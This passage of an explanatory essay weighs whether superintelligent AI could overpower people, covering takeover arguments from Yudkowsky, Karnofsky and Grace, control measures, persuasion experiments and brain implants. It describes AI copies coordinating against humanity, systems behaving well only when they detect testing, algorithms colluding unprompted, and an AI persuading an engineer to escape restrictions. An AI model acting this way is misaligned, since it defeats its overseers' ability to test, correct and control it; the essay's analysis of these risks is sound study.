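Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe intelligence as the ability to predict the world and steer it towards a chosen outcome. Humans started with bare hands and used this ability to get everything that now makes them dangerous to other animals, from spears to nuclear weapons. On this view, starting without hands, money or an army would do little to limit a machine,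 because it could use its intelligence to obtain them. With an internet connection, it could earn money and pay people to work for it.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a superintelligence would win. They point out that a beginner playing chess against Stockfish can safely predict a loss without being able to predict the engine's moves. They also compare us to Aztecs watching the first Spanish ships arrive, who could not have guessed that the strangers had sticks that killed at a distance.

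The chess example doesn't account for unequal starting positions, because both players begin with the same pieces. In a slow game, a grandmaster will beat the best program in the world if the program starts without its queen. A machine that began with no property, legal rights or weapons would be at a greater disadvantage. Whether greater intelligence would give it power over people therefore depends on how far behind it started and whether it could catch up before people reacted.

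Cortés's soldiers were no more intelligent than the Aztecs, so the conquest of Mexico doesn't show that the more intelligent side wins. The Spaniards had horses, as well as steel and guns that Europeans had developed over centuries. Smallpox killed a large part of the population, and tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought alongside fewer than a thousand Spaniards. But the conquest does suggest that a machine wouldn't have to defeat everybody by itself if it could find human allies who hoped to gain from its victory.

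### Several hundred million colleagues

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thinks that machines could overpower people without being more intelligent than them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), he imagines a single AI system that can do whatever a person working remotely can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using another researcher's estimates of both amounts, he calculates that the computers that trained the system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.

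That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and do research on how to run more copies on each one, so there might soon be billions. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

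His argument does not depend on a comprehension gap, because people could follow the work of any one copy about as well as they follow a colleague's. They would lose to the copies as a country loses to a larger one. The argument is much harder to dismiss than the chimpanzee analogy because no one has to show that intelligence can go far beyond the human level.

Karnofsky's argument requires the AI copies to act together against people. He assumes this for the sake of argument and leaves the reasons for later essays. Numbers give little power without coordination. Around 1900, about a thousand officials of the Indian Civil Service governed nearly 300 million people, with an army of mostly Indian soldiers. Indians were as intelligent as the British and far outnumbered them, but for a long time they could not organise well enough to end British rule.

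Copies of one AI system might find it easier to act together, because they would have no differences of language, religion or region. Karnofsky argues that rival companies and governments, each with its own AI, won't keep each other in check if the AIs have more in common with one another than with their owners. The outcome would then depend on how the machines' total numbers and resources compare with people's.

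### A genius in the Stone Age

Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, disputes the link between intelligence and power in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Intelligence produced most of what Bob enjoys, but that intelligence was almost entirely other people's.

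The same holds within a single society, where geniuses live much like everyone else. Grace argues that a machine twice as intelligent as any person would not have technology twice as good, though it could buy a larger share of the technology everyone else was using. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people alive at the time.

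Grace also doubts that intelligence usually overcomes other advantages, such as money, allies and a reputation for honesty. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, doesn't have major influence, and people with an IQ of 130 seem to earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence.

The figures on income are weak evidence about superintelligence. Someone with an IQ of 130 scores higher than about 98% of people, but still thinks at the same speed as everybody else, sleeps at night and cannot make copies of themselves. The elephants are a better example because they show that a cleverer animal may have no way to use its intelligence to control another species, and no reason to try.

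Grace's point about the Manhattan Project applies to one brilliant machine but not to Karnofsky's population of three hundred million copies, which could staff three thousand Manhattan Projects. She largely accepts this. She thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating, and that machines with the combined ability of a million civilisations could probably take over this one. *Response to Katja Grace’s AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) replies more generally that her objections either have answers in existing work or can be avoided by stating the argument slightly differently.

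Grace makes a stronger objection, that much of what a person can do, such as holding property, signing contracts, voting and running for office, depends on what other people allow. People need not allow machines to do any of these things. If a machine does valuable work, its owner gets the money. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on Twitter, but the chatbot's creator looked after the wallet. Machines might therefore do most of the world's thinking without becoming any richer. Grace sees persuasion as the main danger in such a world, because people might willingly give power to machines that spoke movingly about being oppressed.

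She also tests the whole argument by applying it to corporations. A large company pursues goals that differ from most people's and can do things no individual can. By the same reasoning, corporations should have taken control of the future from humanity, but most people don't think they have. The obvious reply is that a company consists of people, who can refuse orders or resign. That seems right, but then the danger depends less on how capable an organisation is than on whether it can do without human cooperation.

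### Power that people can use too

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would drop the word "intelligence" from the discussion. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that power is what matters, and they define it as the ability to modify one's environment. Like Vinding, they think modern humans owe their power to technology rather than to better brains, and they regard AI as another such technology. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

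Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep becoming more capable without any clear limit. They describe two steps from there to disaster, in which capable systems would first gain power and people would then lose control of them. Researchers who worry about superintelligence often think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to give the machines good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor think people should focus on preventing that step by limiting what AI systems have the authority and the means to do.

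Engineers already have many ways to limit what an AI system can do. A program can have access only to the files it needs for its task. A circuit breaker can stop a system when a measurement passes a set limit, and auditors can test the system before and after a company puts it to use. Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend that a person approve every decision, because either the person would approve decisions without checking them or the company would lose business to a competitor with fewer checks.

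They expect companies to want such controls, and cite self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo had the most cautious reputation of four companies and became the market leader. Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that social media went differently. When a car hits someone, everybody can see which company is responsible, but researchers still disagree about what harm recommendation programs have done. This suggests that markets and regulators restrain machines best when people can trace the damage, and a comprehension gap would make damage harder to trace.

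A reader commenting on Grace's essay disputes the claim that people working with AI will keep up with AI. The reader argues that if an AI is better than a person, then two AIs working together should be better than a person and an AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for chess, but they consider chess unusual because it rewards very fast calculation, and they expect few important tasks to be like it.

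A person who adds nothing to the quality of a decision can still decide what it is for. A passenger contributes nothing to flying an aeroplane but chooses where to go, and is safe in that position as long as the pilot goes there. So the disagreement over whether greater intelligence would give machines power over people is less about intelligence than about whether machines do what their users want. If they do, more capable machines make people more powerful. If they don't, having them doesn't help, just as having the best soldiers in Egypt didn't help the last sultans of Saladin's dynasty, whom those soldiers overthrew.

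Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and it raises problems of its own. This is a large omission for the question of machine power, because an army that limits its machines' authority may lose to one that doesn't and would have no legal remedy afterwards.

### What gorillas could not do

Unlike the gorillas' ancestors, AI developers have considerable control over what they create and where they use it. They can reward the behaviour they want, run the same test on thousands of identical copies, including tests designed to appear unmonitored, examine some of what happens inside a system, and return to an earlier version if they dislike a new one.

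These advantages could make up for a large difference in intelligence, but they have limits. One is that testing can miss rare failures. Suppose a system does something disastrous once in a million uses. Testers who try it 100,000 times have less than a 10% chance of seeing the failure. If the public then uses the system a hundred million times a day, the failure will happen about a hundred times a day.

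A system might also behave well because it can tell that people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an ordinary engineering problem. They point out that developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to detect deception, and that any system would have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone gave it important ones. A robot that stole paperclips when sent to buy them, for example, would not be put in charge of a factory. This argument is convincing for machines that misunderstand instructions, but less so for a machine that understands them and has different goals, because such a machine would do the minor jobs well.

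Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers adjust billions of numbers in these systems until the answers are good enough, without really designing the systems or knowing what aims, if any, this process has produced.

Rulers have trained servants for loyalty before, with mixed results. In the 1240s the sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought large numbers of Turkish boys as slaves and had them brought up as soldiers, or Mamluks. He chose them because they had no families or allies in Egypt and owed everything to him. He decided what they learned and where they served, but he also gave them weapons. They served him well, but in 1250, soon after his death, they murdered his heir and took power. Mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517.

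A few companies decide what to train, and the rest of humanity can influence them only through governments, courts and markets. Those means are far better than anything gorillas had, but they work best before a society depends on the machines, because a government can forbid a new system much more easily than it can switch off one that already runs the hospitals.

### Governing people who know more

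Much greater expertise does not by itself put experts in charge. Voters dismiss finance ministers who know far more economics than they do. Company directors fire chief executives, patients change surgeons, and clients tell their lawyers to settle. In April 1951 President Truman removed General Douglas MacArthur, a soldier for half a century, from command in the Korean War.

Non-experts manage this partly through incentives. Suppose a mechanic can make an extra £200 by recommending a repair that a car doesn't need. If *p* is the chance that the customer finds out, *L* is what the mechanic would then lose and *G* is what he gains by cheating, honesty pays when

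$$pL > G$$

If a mechanic who cheats a customer has a 5% chance of being caught and losing £10,000 of future business, cheating costs him £500 on average. That is more than he gains by it, so he does better to be honest. If the chance of being caught falls to 1%, the average cost falls to £100 and cheating pays. The customer doesn't need to understand engines, but somebody has to be able to discover the cheating. This is one way a comprehension gap could lead to a gap in power.

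In 2008 the economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson compared almost 100,000 house sales near Chicago and found that estate agents got about 3.7% more for their own houses than for similar houses belonging to clients. The agents also kept their own houses on the market about nine and a half days longer. An agent may earn only about $150 from an extra $10,000 on a client's sale price, and so has reason to advise the client to accept an early offer. Clients lost money by knowing less than their agents, but competition and the right to choose another agent kept the loss fairly small.

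The right to dismiss an expert is useful only if there is someone else to turn to. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the board was leaving. The directors had full legal authority to fire him, but they could not make the decision last without employees willing to work under someone else.

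### When every expert is a machine

Some of these arrangements would still work if machines replaced the experts. As with AI interpreters, people could still judge the machines by their results when those are clear and come soon.

Incentives would change more. A machine doesn't need a salary, and it may not care about keeping its job. Courts could still fine the company that owns it, which gives the company a reason to look for problems. Developers can also shape a machine's behaviour through training far more thoroughly than any employer can shape a worker's through pay. However, people would lose the protection they get when experts face the same risks they do. A pilot wants to land safely because she is on the plane, and a doctor who approves a dangerous vaccine may have to give it to his own children.

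Machines could remain rivals if they came from different developers and gained from exposing each other's mistakes. Grace imagines incredible virtual prosecutors facing incredible virtual defence lawyers, with much the same outcome as before. Experiments with simple pricing programs give some reason to doubt this. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) let such programs compete in a simulated market, where they learned by trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level. When one program cut its price, the others cut theirs temporarily, then gradually raised them again, which made undercutting unprofitable. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

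A better safeguard may be an arrangement Narayanan and Kapoor mention, in which simple, reliable AI systems supervise more powerful but less reliable ones. People do something similar when they employ an auditor who could not run the company. This works if checking is much easier than doing, as it often is in accounting and mathematics, but it works less well for judging whether a defence strategy is wise.

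Dismissal is the arrangement most at risk. People could replace one machine with another, as voters replace one party with another, and that would help a good deal if the machines really differed. But they could dismiss machines in general only if enough people still knew how to do the work, or if they could tolerate going without it. Airlines make pilots practise flying by hand for this reason. To keep that option, a country would have to pay for a reserve of human doctors, engineers and judges, possibly for decades, even though they were slower and worse than the machines and it hoped never to need them.

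### Champion debaters against chatbots

Persuasion is a good test of whether ability turns into influence, because a machine that could talk people into things would not need rights or weapons of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people in Britain and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The researchers compared the change with what happened after a chat about something unrelated to politics:

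| Persuaders | Number of people | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | none | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

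The machines won by writing more and faster, not by finding arguments that no human could have thought of. They replied in less than a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters vanished. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. This looks like a small case of Bostrom's speed superintelligence. The people the AI was persuading could understand every sentence but didn't have time to check them all.

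In the fourth experiment, people talked either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence per person, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. This does not quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who had already objected that people often give to charity of their own accord. Getting people to donate up to a pound to a good cause is weak evidence about whether a machine could talk someone into betraying an employer.

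Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers questioned many of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision four and a half months later.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, found that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions. But the conversations that changed attitudes most were not reliably the ones that led to action, and filling a conversation with information was less effective at prompting action than at changing opinions.

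### Getting people to listen

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people for their attention, which doesn't happen in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to how a machine might influence its users. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

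Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through a debate.

This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could quietly change a population's mind on any subject. It is weaker evidence about subjects that people bring up every day, such as their health or their marriage. A small effect can also matter at scale. If an assistant with a hundred million users changed the minds of 1% of them, that would be a million people, and no single user would have noticed anything odd.

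Political campaigns have run into the same obstacle. A Democratic consulting firm told CBS News that its more than three million texts had led to about 35,000 conversations between voters and its AI, or little more than one per hundred texts (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). Even if one in five of those conversations persuaded a voter, the texts would have changed about 7,000 minds, and many of them would probably have changed back before long. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful but not revolutionary.

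*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuasion, we should be able to see it working by now, and we don't. The American midterm elections in November offer some support for this argument. *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* (CNA, 2026) reports that campaigns and their allies spent more than $187 million promoting advertisements made with AI, mostly for Republicans, and that the Democrats won easily. But most of this money paid for altered or absurd videos, not conversations. One expert told CNA that some attempts at interference may not have come to light. Successful covert persuasion would be difficult to distinguish from people changing their minds on their own.

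The evidence so far favours Grace's view that ability turns into power only where people or circumstances allow it. The machines were better than the world's best debaters but could not get voters to answer a text message. However, influence over mass opinion may be the wrong test. A machine trying to escape its restrictions might need help from only one engineer with the right password, and engineers who work with AI already spend much of the day talking to it.

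## Could people keep up by augmenting themselves?

People might be able to improve their own brains, which chimpanzees could not do when humans began to overtake them. Several writers who fear that we will end up like chimpanzees want us to become more capable as the machines do. The three ways to try are implants that link the brain to a computer, biological changes such as selecting or editing genes, and constant reliance on AI assistants outside the body.

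### Cyborgs and cows

Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, tried implants on himself. In 2002 surgeons put an array of electrodes into a nerve in his left forearm. When he closed his hand in New York, a robot hand closed in his laboratory in Reading, 3,400 miles away. His wife Irena had a similar implant, and his nervous system received a pulse whenever she moved her hand, according to Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters*.

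Warwick (2016), in *Homo Technologicus*, distinguishes four types of technology: devices that people wear or carry, implants that don't touch the nervous system, implants in the nervous system that treat an illness, and implants in the nervous system that raise someone well above normal human performance. He thinks only the last would create a new kind of being, which he calls *Homo technologicus*. Its members might sense ultrasound, remember things that never happened to them, and communicate by thought alone. He asks whether people who decline the upgrade should be allowed to take on a role "rather like a chimpanzee's relationship with a human today".

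Warwick expects upgraded humans to treat an ordinary human who objects to their plans as people would treat a cow that walked into a room and mooed, by ignoring it, removing it and soon killing it. He told Scientific American that people without implants would be "some sort of subspecies". Boran's *Where man and machine will meet* quotes him asking why augmented humans should listen to ordinary ones at all.

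The cow is a poor comparison for an unaugmented person, because she can say what she objects to. Augmented people would understand her, since they would have grown up speaking her language, and some of them might be her children. Warwick assumes that people's values would change along with their abilities, but he gives little reason to think so. His experiment doesn't provide one, because he learned about as much from receiving a pulse each time his wife moved her hand as he would have from a tap on the arm.

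Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for improving human thinking with machines. He thought it was probably a much easier route to superhuman ability than AI alone, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. But he feared that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". He argued that humans had evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly and that amplified humans would inherit that attitude, whereas a mind built from scratch might be more benign.

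### Merging as a way out

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by the end of this century, humans without neural implants would be "unable to meaningfully participate in dialogues" with those who had them. The Nature Institute's *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?*, a sceptical review, quotes the passage. Kurzweil's unaugmented humans lose comprehension, rather than the power and standing they lose in Warwick's account.

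In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil expects people to begin connecting the outer layers of their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. AI would then be "an extension of ourselves" and no longer a competitor. He writes that the artificial parts of our minds will by then have thousands of times the capacity of the biological parts, and that the expansion will reach many millions of times by 2045.

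Elon Musk gives the chimpanzees' fate as a reason for people to augment themselves. He told Axios that his brain-implant company, Neuralink, aimed at a "symbiosis" with AI that would spread intelligence widely, so that governments and large corporations could not monopolize it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he explained the aim in terms of communication speed. If an AI can communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second and a person at a few bits, he said, then for the AI "it's like talking to a tree". He added that two people would both need implants to talk to each other at high speed, because a listener without one couldn't absorb the signals fast enough. That is one way Kurzweil's prediction might come true.

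Whether implants would spread intelligence or concentrate it depends partly on how many people could get one. Musk announced at the end of 2025 that Neuralink would begin high-volume production. Carolina Aguilar, who runs a competing company, told The Debrief (*Neuralink Reaches 21 Patients*) that she took this to mean hundreds of implants a year, then the low thousands, and perhaps eventually tens of thousands. At 50,000 a year, giving one to everyone now alive would take 160,000 years. Production could grow far faster, as it did for mobile phones, but people with implants would be a small minority for a long time.

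People with much greater abilities could turn them into political privilege, whether they were a minority or a majority. The introduction to *Human Enhancement Technologies and Our Merger with Machines* (Barfield and Blodgett-Ford, 2021) summarises an argument by Sayoko Blodgett-Ford, a lawyer, that unenhanced people might lose the vote if certain enhancements became common among voters. Something similar has happened before. Southern American states used literacy tests for decades to keep Black citizens from voting, even though the people who set and marked the tests were no more intelligent than those they turned away.

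### Ten bits a second

Musk's argument about speed can be checked, because researchers have measured how fast people take in and give out information. They measure it in bits per second. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one of 1,024 equally likely options takes ten bits.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected decades of such measurements and found that most came out near 10 bits per second. An expert typist, for example, manages 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is

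$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{second}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{second}}$$

People take in information slowly even when finger speed doesn't limit them. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder took in the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, before making any solving moves.

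For AI, the persuasion experiments with champion debaters give a convenient figure of 294 words in under a second, which at five bits a word is more than 1,400 bits per second. The other figures below are mostly Zheng and Meister's:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising a string of binary digits | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
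| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| AI chatbot writing a reply | more than 1,400 |

These numbers depend on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) gives 39 bits per second for speech when measured by its sounds, but only about 13 when measured by its words. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, whose objection appears in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought and not to the unconscious control of movement, which handles most of the information passing through a person. They may well be right, but people would need deliberate thought to follow a superintelligence.

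Musk's terabits measure raw data. Computers can move data that fast, but hardly any of it consists of finished thoughts. People also take in raw data quickly: Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye at 1.6 billion bits per second. The chatbot produces finished words only about a hundred times faster than a person, though a company can run many copies at once.

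### What implants had achieved by 2026

Brain implants have improved quickly from a low level. A 2021 review, *Signal Generation, Acquisition, and Processing in Brain Machine Interfaces*, put the speed of commercial implants below 3 bits per second. Neuralink's first user, Noland Arbaugh, reached about 8 in 2024. By January 2026 the company had 21 users, and one of them, Nick, passed 10 within a week of starting, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). He used his implant to control a robot arm, which let him gesture and feed himself. This is a large gain for people who cannot move their hands.

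It is also roughly the rate an able-bodied person gets from a mouse. Tesla North gives that rate as 8 to 10 bits per second, though results vary with the test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found about 5 to 6 for a mouse, and less than half a bit for a device that needs no surgery. Implants that decode speech are in the same range as the mouse. In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Francisco decoded a paralysed woman's attempts to speak at 78 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. That is 6.5 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's method, before subtracting the errors.

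Paradromics, another implant maker, claims more than 200 bits per second for its Connexus device. That figure comes from a benchmark of how much information the device can carry, which doesn't measure how fast a person can decide what to say. Musk hoped in 2024 that implants might reach a million bits per second within five years, which would take nearly seventeen doublings from 10 bits per second.

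### Is the connection the bottleneck?

A faster connection helps only if the brain has more to send through it, or can use more of what arrives. The example of the speedcubers suggests that neither is true, since they spend about as long studying the cube as turning it. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated that the process by which people select what to attend to has a capacity of only 3 to 4 bits per second. *Thinking Slowly*, Caltech's account of Zheng and Meister's work, concludes that people would communicate through a neural interface at the same 10 bits per second as they do without one.

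Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics and has good reason to be optimistic, reads the evidence similarly. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he accepts that human perception and behaviour seem to stay below 50 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) adds that much of the complexity in what people do comes from the body, lower-level nerve circuits and shared context. An implant with more electrodes could record more of the brain's activity without helping people form intentions any faster.

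Even if implants did let people express themselves much faster, they would still have to take in the answers. *Leverage Laws* (2026) expresses the time that a person and an AI need for an exchange as

$$t = \frac{\alpha I}{\rho_{\text{in}}} + \frac{(1-\alpha) I}{\rho_{\text{out}}}$$

where *I* is the total information, α is the share that goes from the person to the AI, and the two values of ρ are the speeds in each direction. Suppose an exchange involves 10,000 bits, of which the person supplies a tenth at 10 bits per second and reads the rest at 40. It takes 100 seconds plus 225, or 325 in all. An implant that let her send a thousand bits per second would cut that only to 226 seconds.

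Sending information into the brain looks harder to improve, because the eyes already provide a very fast connection. Vinge thought a link to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but Zheng and Meister estimate that the nerve can already carry up to a hundred million, and that a reader uses only a few dozen bits per second. A faster link might not help people understand more, just as a high-speed link to a university library would not help a chimpanzee understand chemistry.

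People can also make important decisions at a low information rate. A chess grandmaster who thinks for three minutes and picks one of thirty legal moves has produced about five bits, or less than 0.03 bits per second, and that move may decide a world championship. Whether to drop the atomic bomb was, put crudely, a one-bit question. People can stay in charge at very low rates if they understand their options, but the comprehension gap threatens that understanding.

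Kurzweil's proposal to add artificial layers to the cortex addresses the right problem, because it would increase the brain's capacity to think as well as its speed of communication, but nobody has built anything close to this. Neuralink's second user had about 400 working electrodes, or one for every 40 million neurons in the cortex, and the device was designed to read his intended movements. Adding to someone's reasoning would require knowing how the cortex represents ideas and how to write new ones into it. Vinge thought that high-speed connections beyond the brain's existing pathways might have to be added while the brain was forming in the embryo.

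### Selecting embryos

Biological enhancement would avoid the connection problem by changing the brain itself. In a paper that Barfield and Blodgett-Ford summarise, Marcelo de Araujo compares editing an embryo's genes with creating several embryos and choosing the one whose genes predict the highest ability.

The gains from embryo selection look small. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos using the genetic predictors then available would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had earlier estimated about 11.5 points with near-perfect predictors. They also described how to gain much more by growing eggs and sperm from the selected embryos' cells and repeating the selection for several generations in the laboratory.

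Even genetic enhancement would probably be too slow. A child whose parents chose her genes this year would finish a doctorate in about 2053, while AI developers now release better models every few months. Biological enhancement might matter a great deal if superintelligence were a century away. On the timetables most AI developers now expect, enhancement could help mainly if governments agreed to delay superintelligence until the enhanced children had grown up.

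### Learning with an assistant, and without one

Relying on AI assistants requires no surgery, and it is the only one of the three approaches that large numbers of people have tried. Musk considers it already a form of augmentation, and said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that anyone with a phone and a laptop is a cyborg. Warwick disagrees, and puts phones in the same category as pens and bicycles. Whether people who use assistants come to understand more is a more important question than whether they count as augmented.

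An AI assistant's effect on people's own skills depends heavily on how it works. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues let nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practise mathematics with or without help from GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without help, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. Other students used a version that gave hints prepared by teachers and withheld the answers. They did 127% better than the unassisted students in practice and about as well in the exam.

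An assistant designed for teaching can improve learning. In an experiment at Harvard, Greg Kestin and colleagues found that physics students learned more than twice as much from an AI tutor as from a well-run class on the same material, and in less time. In the experiment with junior programmers, those who asked for explanations also tended to learn more.

People can also lose skills they already have. Researchers in Poland compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors did without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of patients before and about 22% after. The study was not randomised, so something else may have changed as well, but the drop is large enough to worry about. Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays–Chapter 7* warns of a wider "cyborg slide", in which people also lose the ability to enjoy solitude or feel real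 empathy. That is an opinion for now, with much less evidence behind it than the worry about skills.

These experiments lasted from a few hours to a few months, mostly used systems much weaker than those of late 2026, and covered material that people already knew how to teach. They show that an assistant can teach a student what humans understand, provided she still does some of the thinking. We can't tell from them whether an assistant could also teach her what a superintelligence understands. At that level, doing some of the thinking might make her too slow to be useful.

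### Which part has kept up?

If implants eventually do everything Kurzweil expects, the artificial part of a mind would have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. The brain would then supply less than 0.1% of the total, and by 2045 less than a millionth. The combined mind might well keep pace with any AI, but mainly because it contained one. A rival without the brain would have nearly the same capacity and would not be slowed by a biological component.

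One reply is that the machine would be part of the person. In a 1998 paper, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. They argued that the notebook should count as part of his mind because, when he looks up a museum's address, it does for him what memory does for other people. If they are right, an implant or even a phone could also be part of someone's mind. But Otto wrote the address down himself after learning it. A person whose implant supplied a conclusion from a million steps of reasoning would never have considered the reasons, and would be relying on the implant much as she would rely on an outside expert.

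A more complete merger might give her the reasons too, as thoughts of her own. Something would then have kept up, but it may be hard to say whether it was still her. Vinge imagined a mind that had grown for thousands of years, and asked what fellow-feeling it could have with the person it once was. Children also become adults whose thinking they could not have followed, and we don't say that the child has been left behind. But growing up takes many years and happens mostly through the child's own learning. If the change took an afternoon and nearly all of the new mind came from a company's data centre, it would be harder to distinguish from replacement.

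Musk suggested a more modest role for the biological part on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he said humans might serve as a "source of will". The cortex is much more intelligent than the older limbic system, yet it works mostly to satisfy limbic drives such as hunger and sex, and an AI might serve the whole human brain in the same way. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body, and animals whose cortex neglected the body's needs would have left no descendants. An AI has no such history, so its developers would have to make it loyal by some other means. If they succeeded, people could simply type what they wanted and would hardly need the implant.

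If they failed, the implant could make matters worse. Warwick notes that doctors already treat depression with electrodes deep in the brain that produce positive feelings, and that a computer could easily use the same method to produce good feelings in some circumstances and bad ones in others. A machine connected this way could change what its owner wanted, and her approval would then not show that it was doing what she would otherwise have chosen.

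## What would a subordinate position be like?

Suppose that people could neither control superintelligent machines nor keep up with them. Machines would then decide people's fate. Chimpanzees live like that under humans, but so do spaniels, hens and, for a few years, babies, and their lives have little in common. Writers have proposed at least five models for people's position:

| Model | Who decides | Who benefits | What protects the weaker side |
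|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | People, often without thinking of the animals | People, when they want the land | Remoteness and some people's sympathy |
| Pets | The owner | Both | The owner's affection |
| Livestock | The farmer | Mostly the farmer | The animal's price and welfare laws |
| Small children | The parents | Mostly the child | Love, relatives and the courts |
| Pensioners living on savings | Politicians, judges and fund managers, and the pensioners themselves | Pensioners and the firms that use their savings | Property law and the vote |

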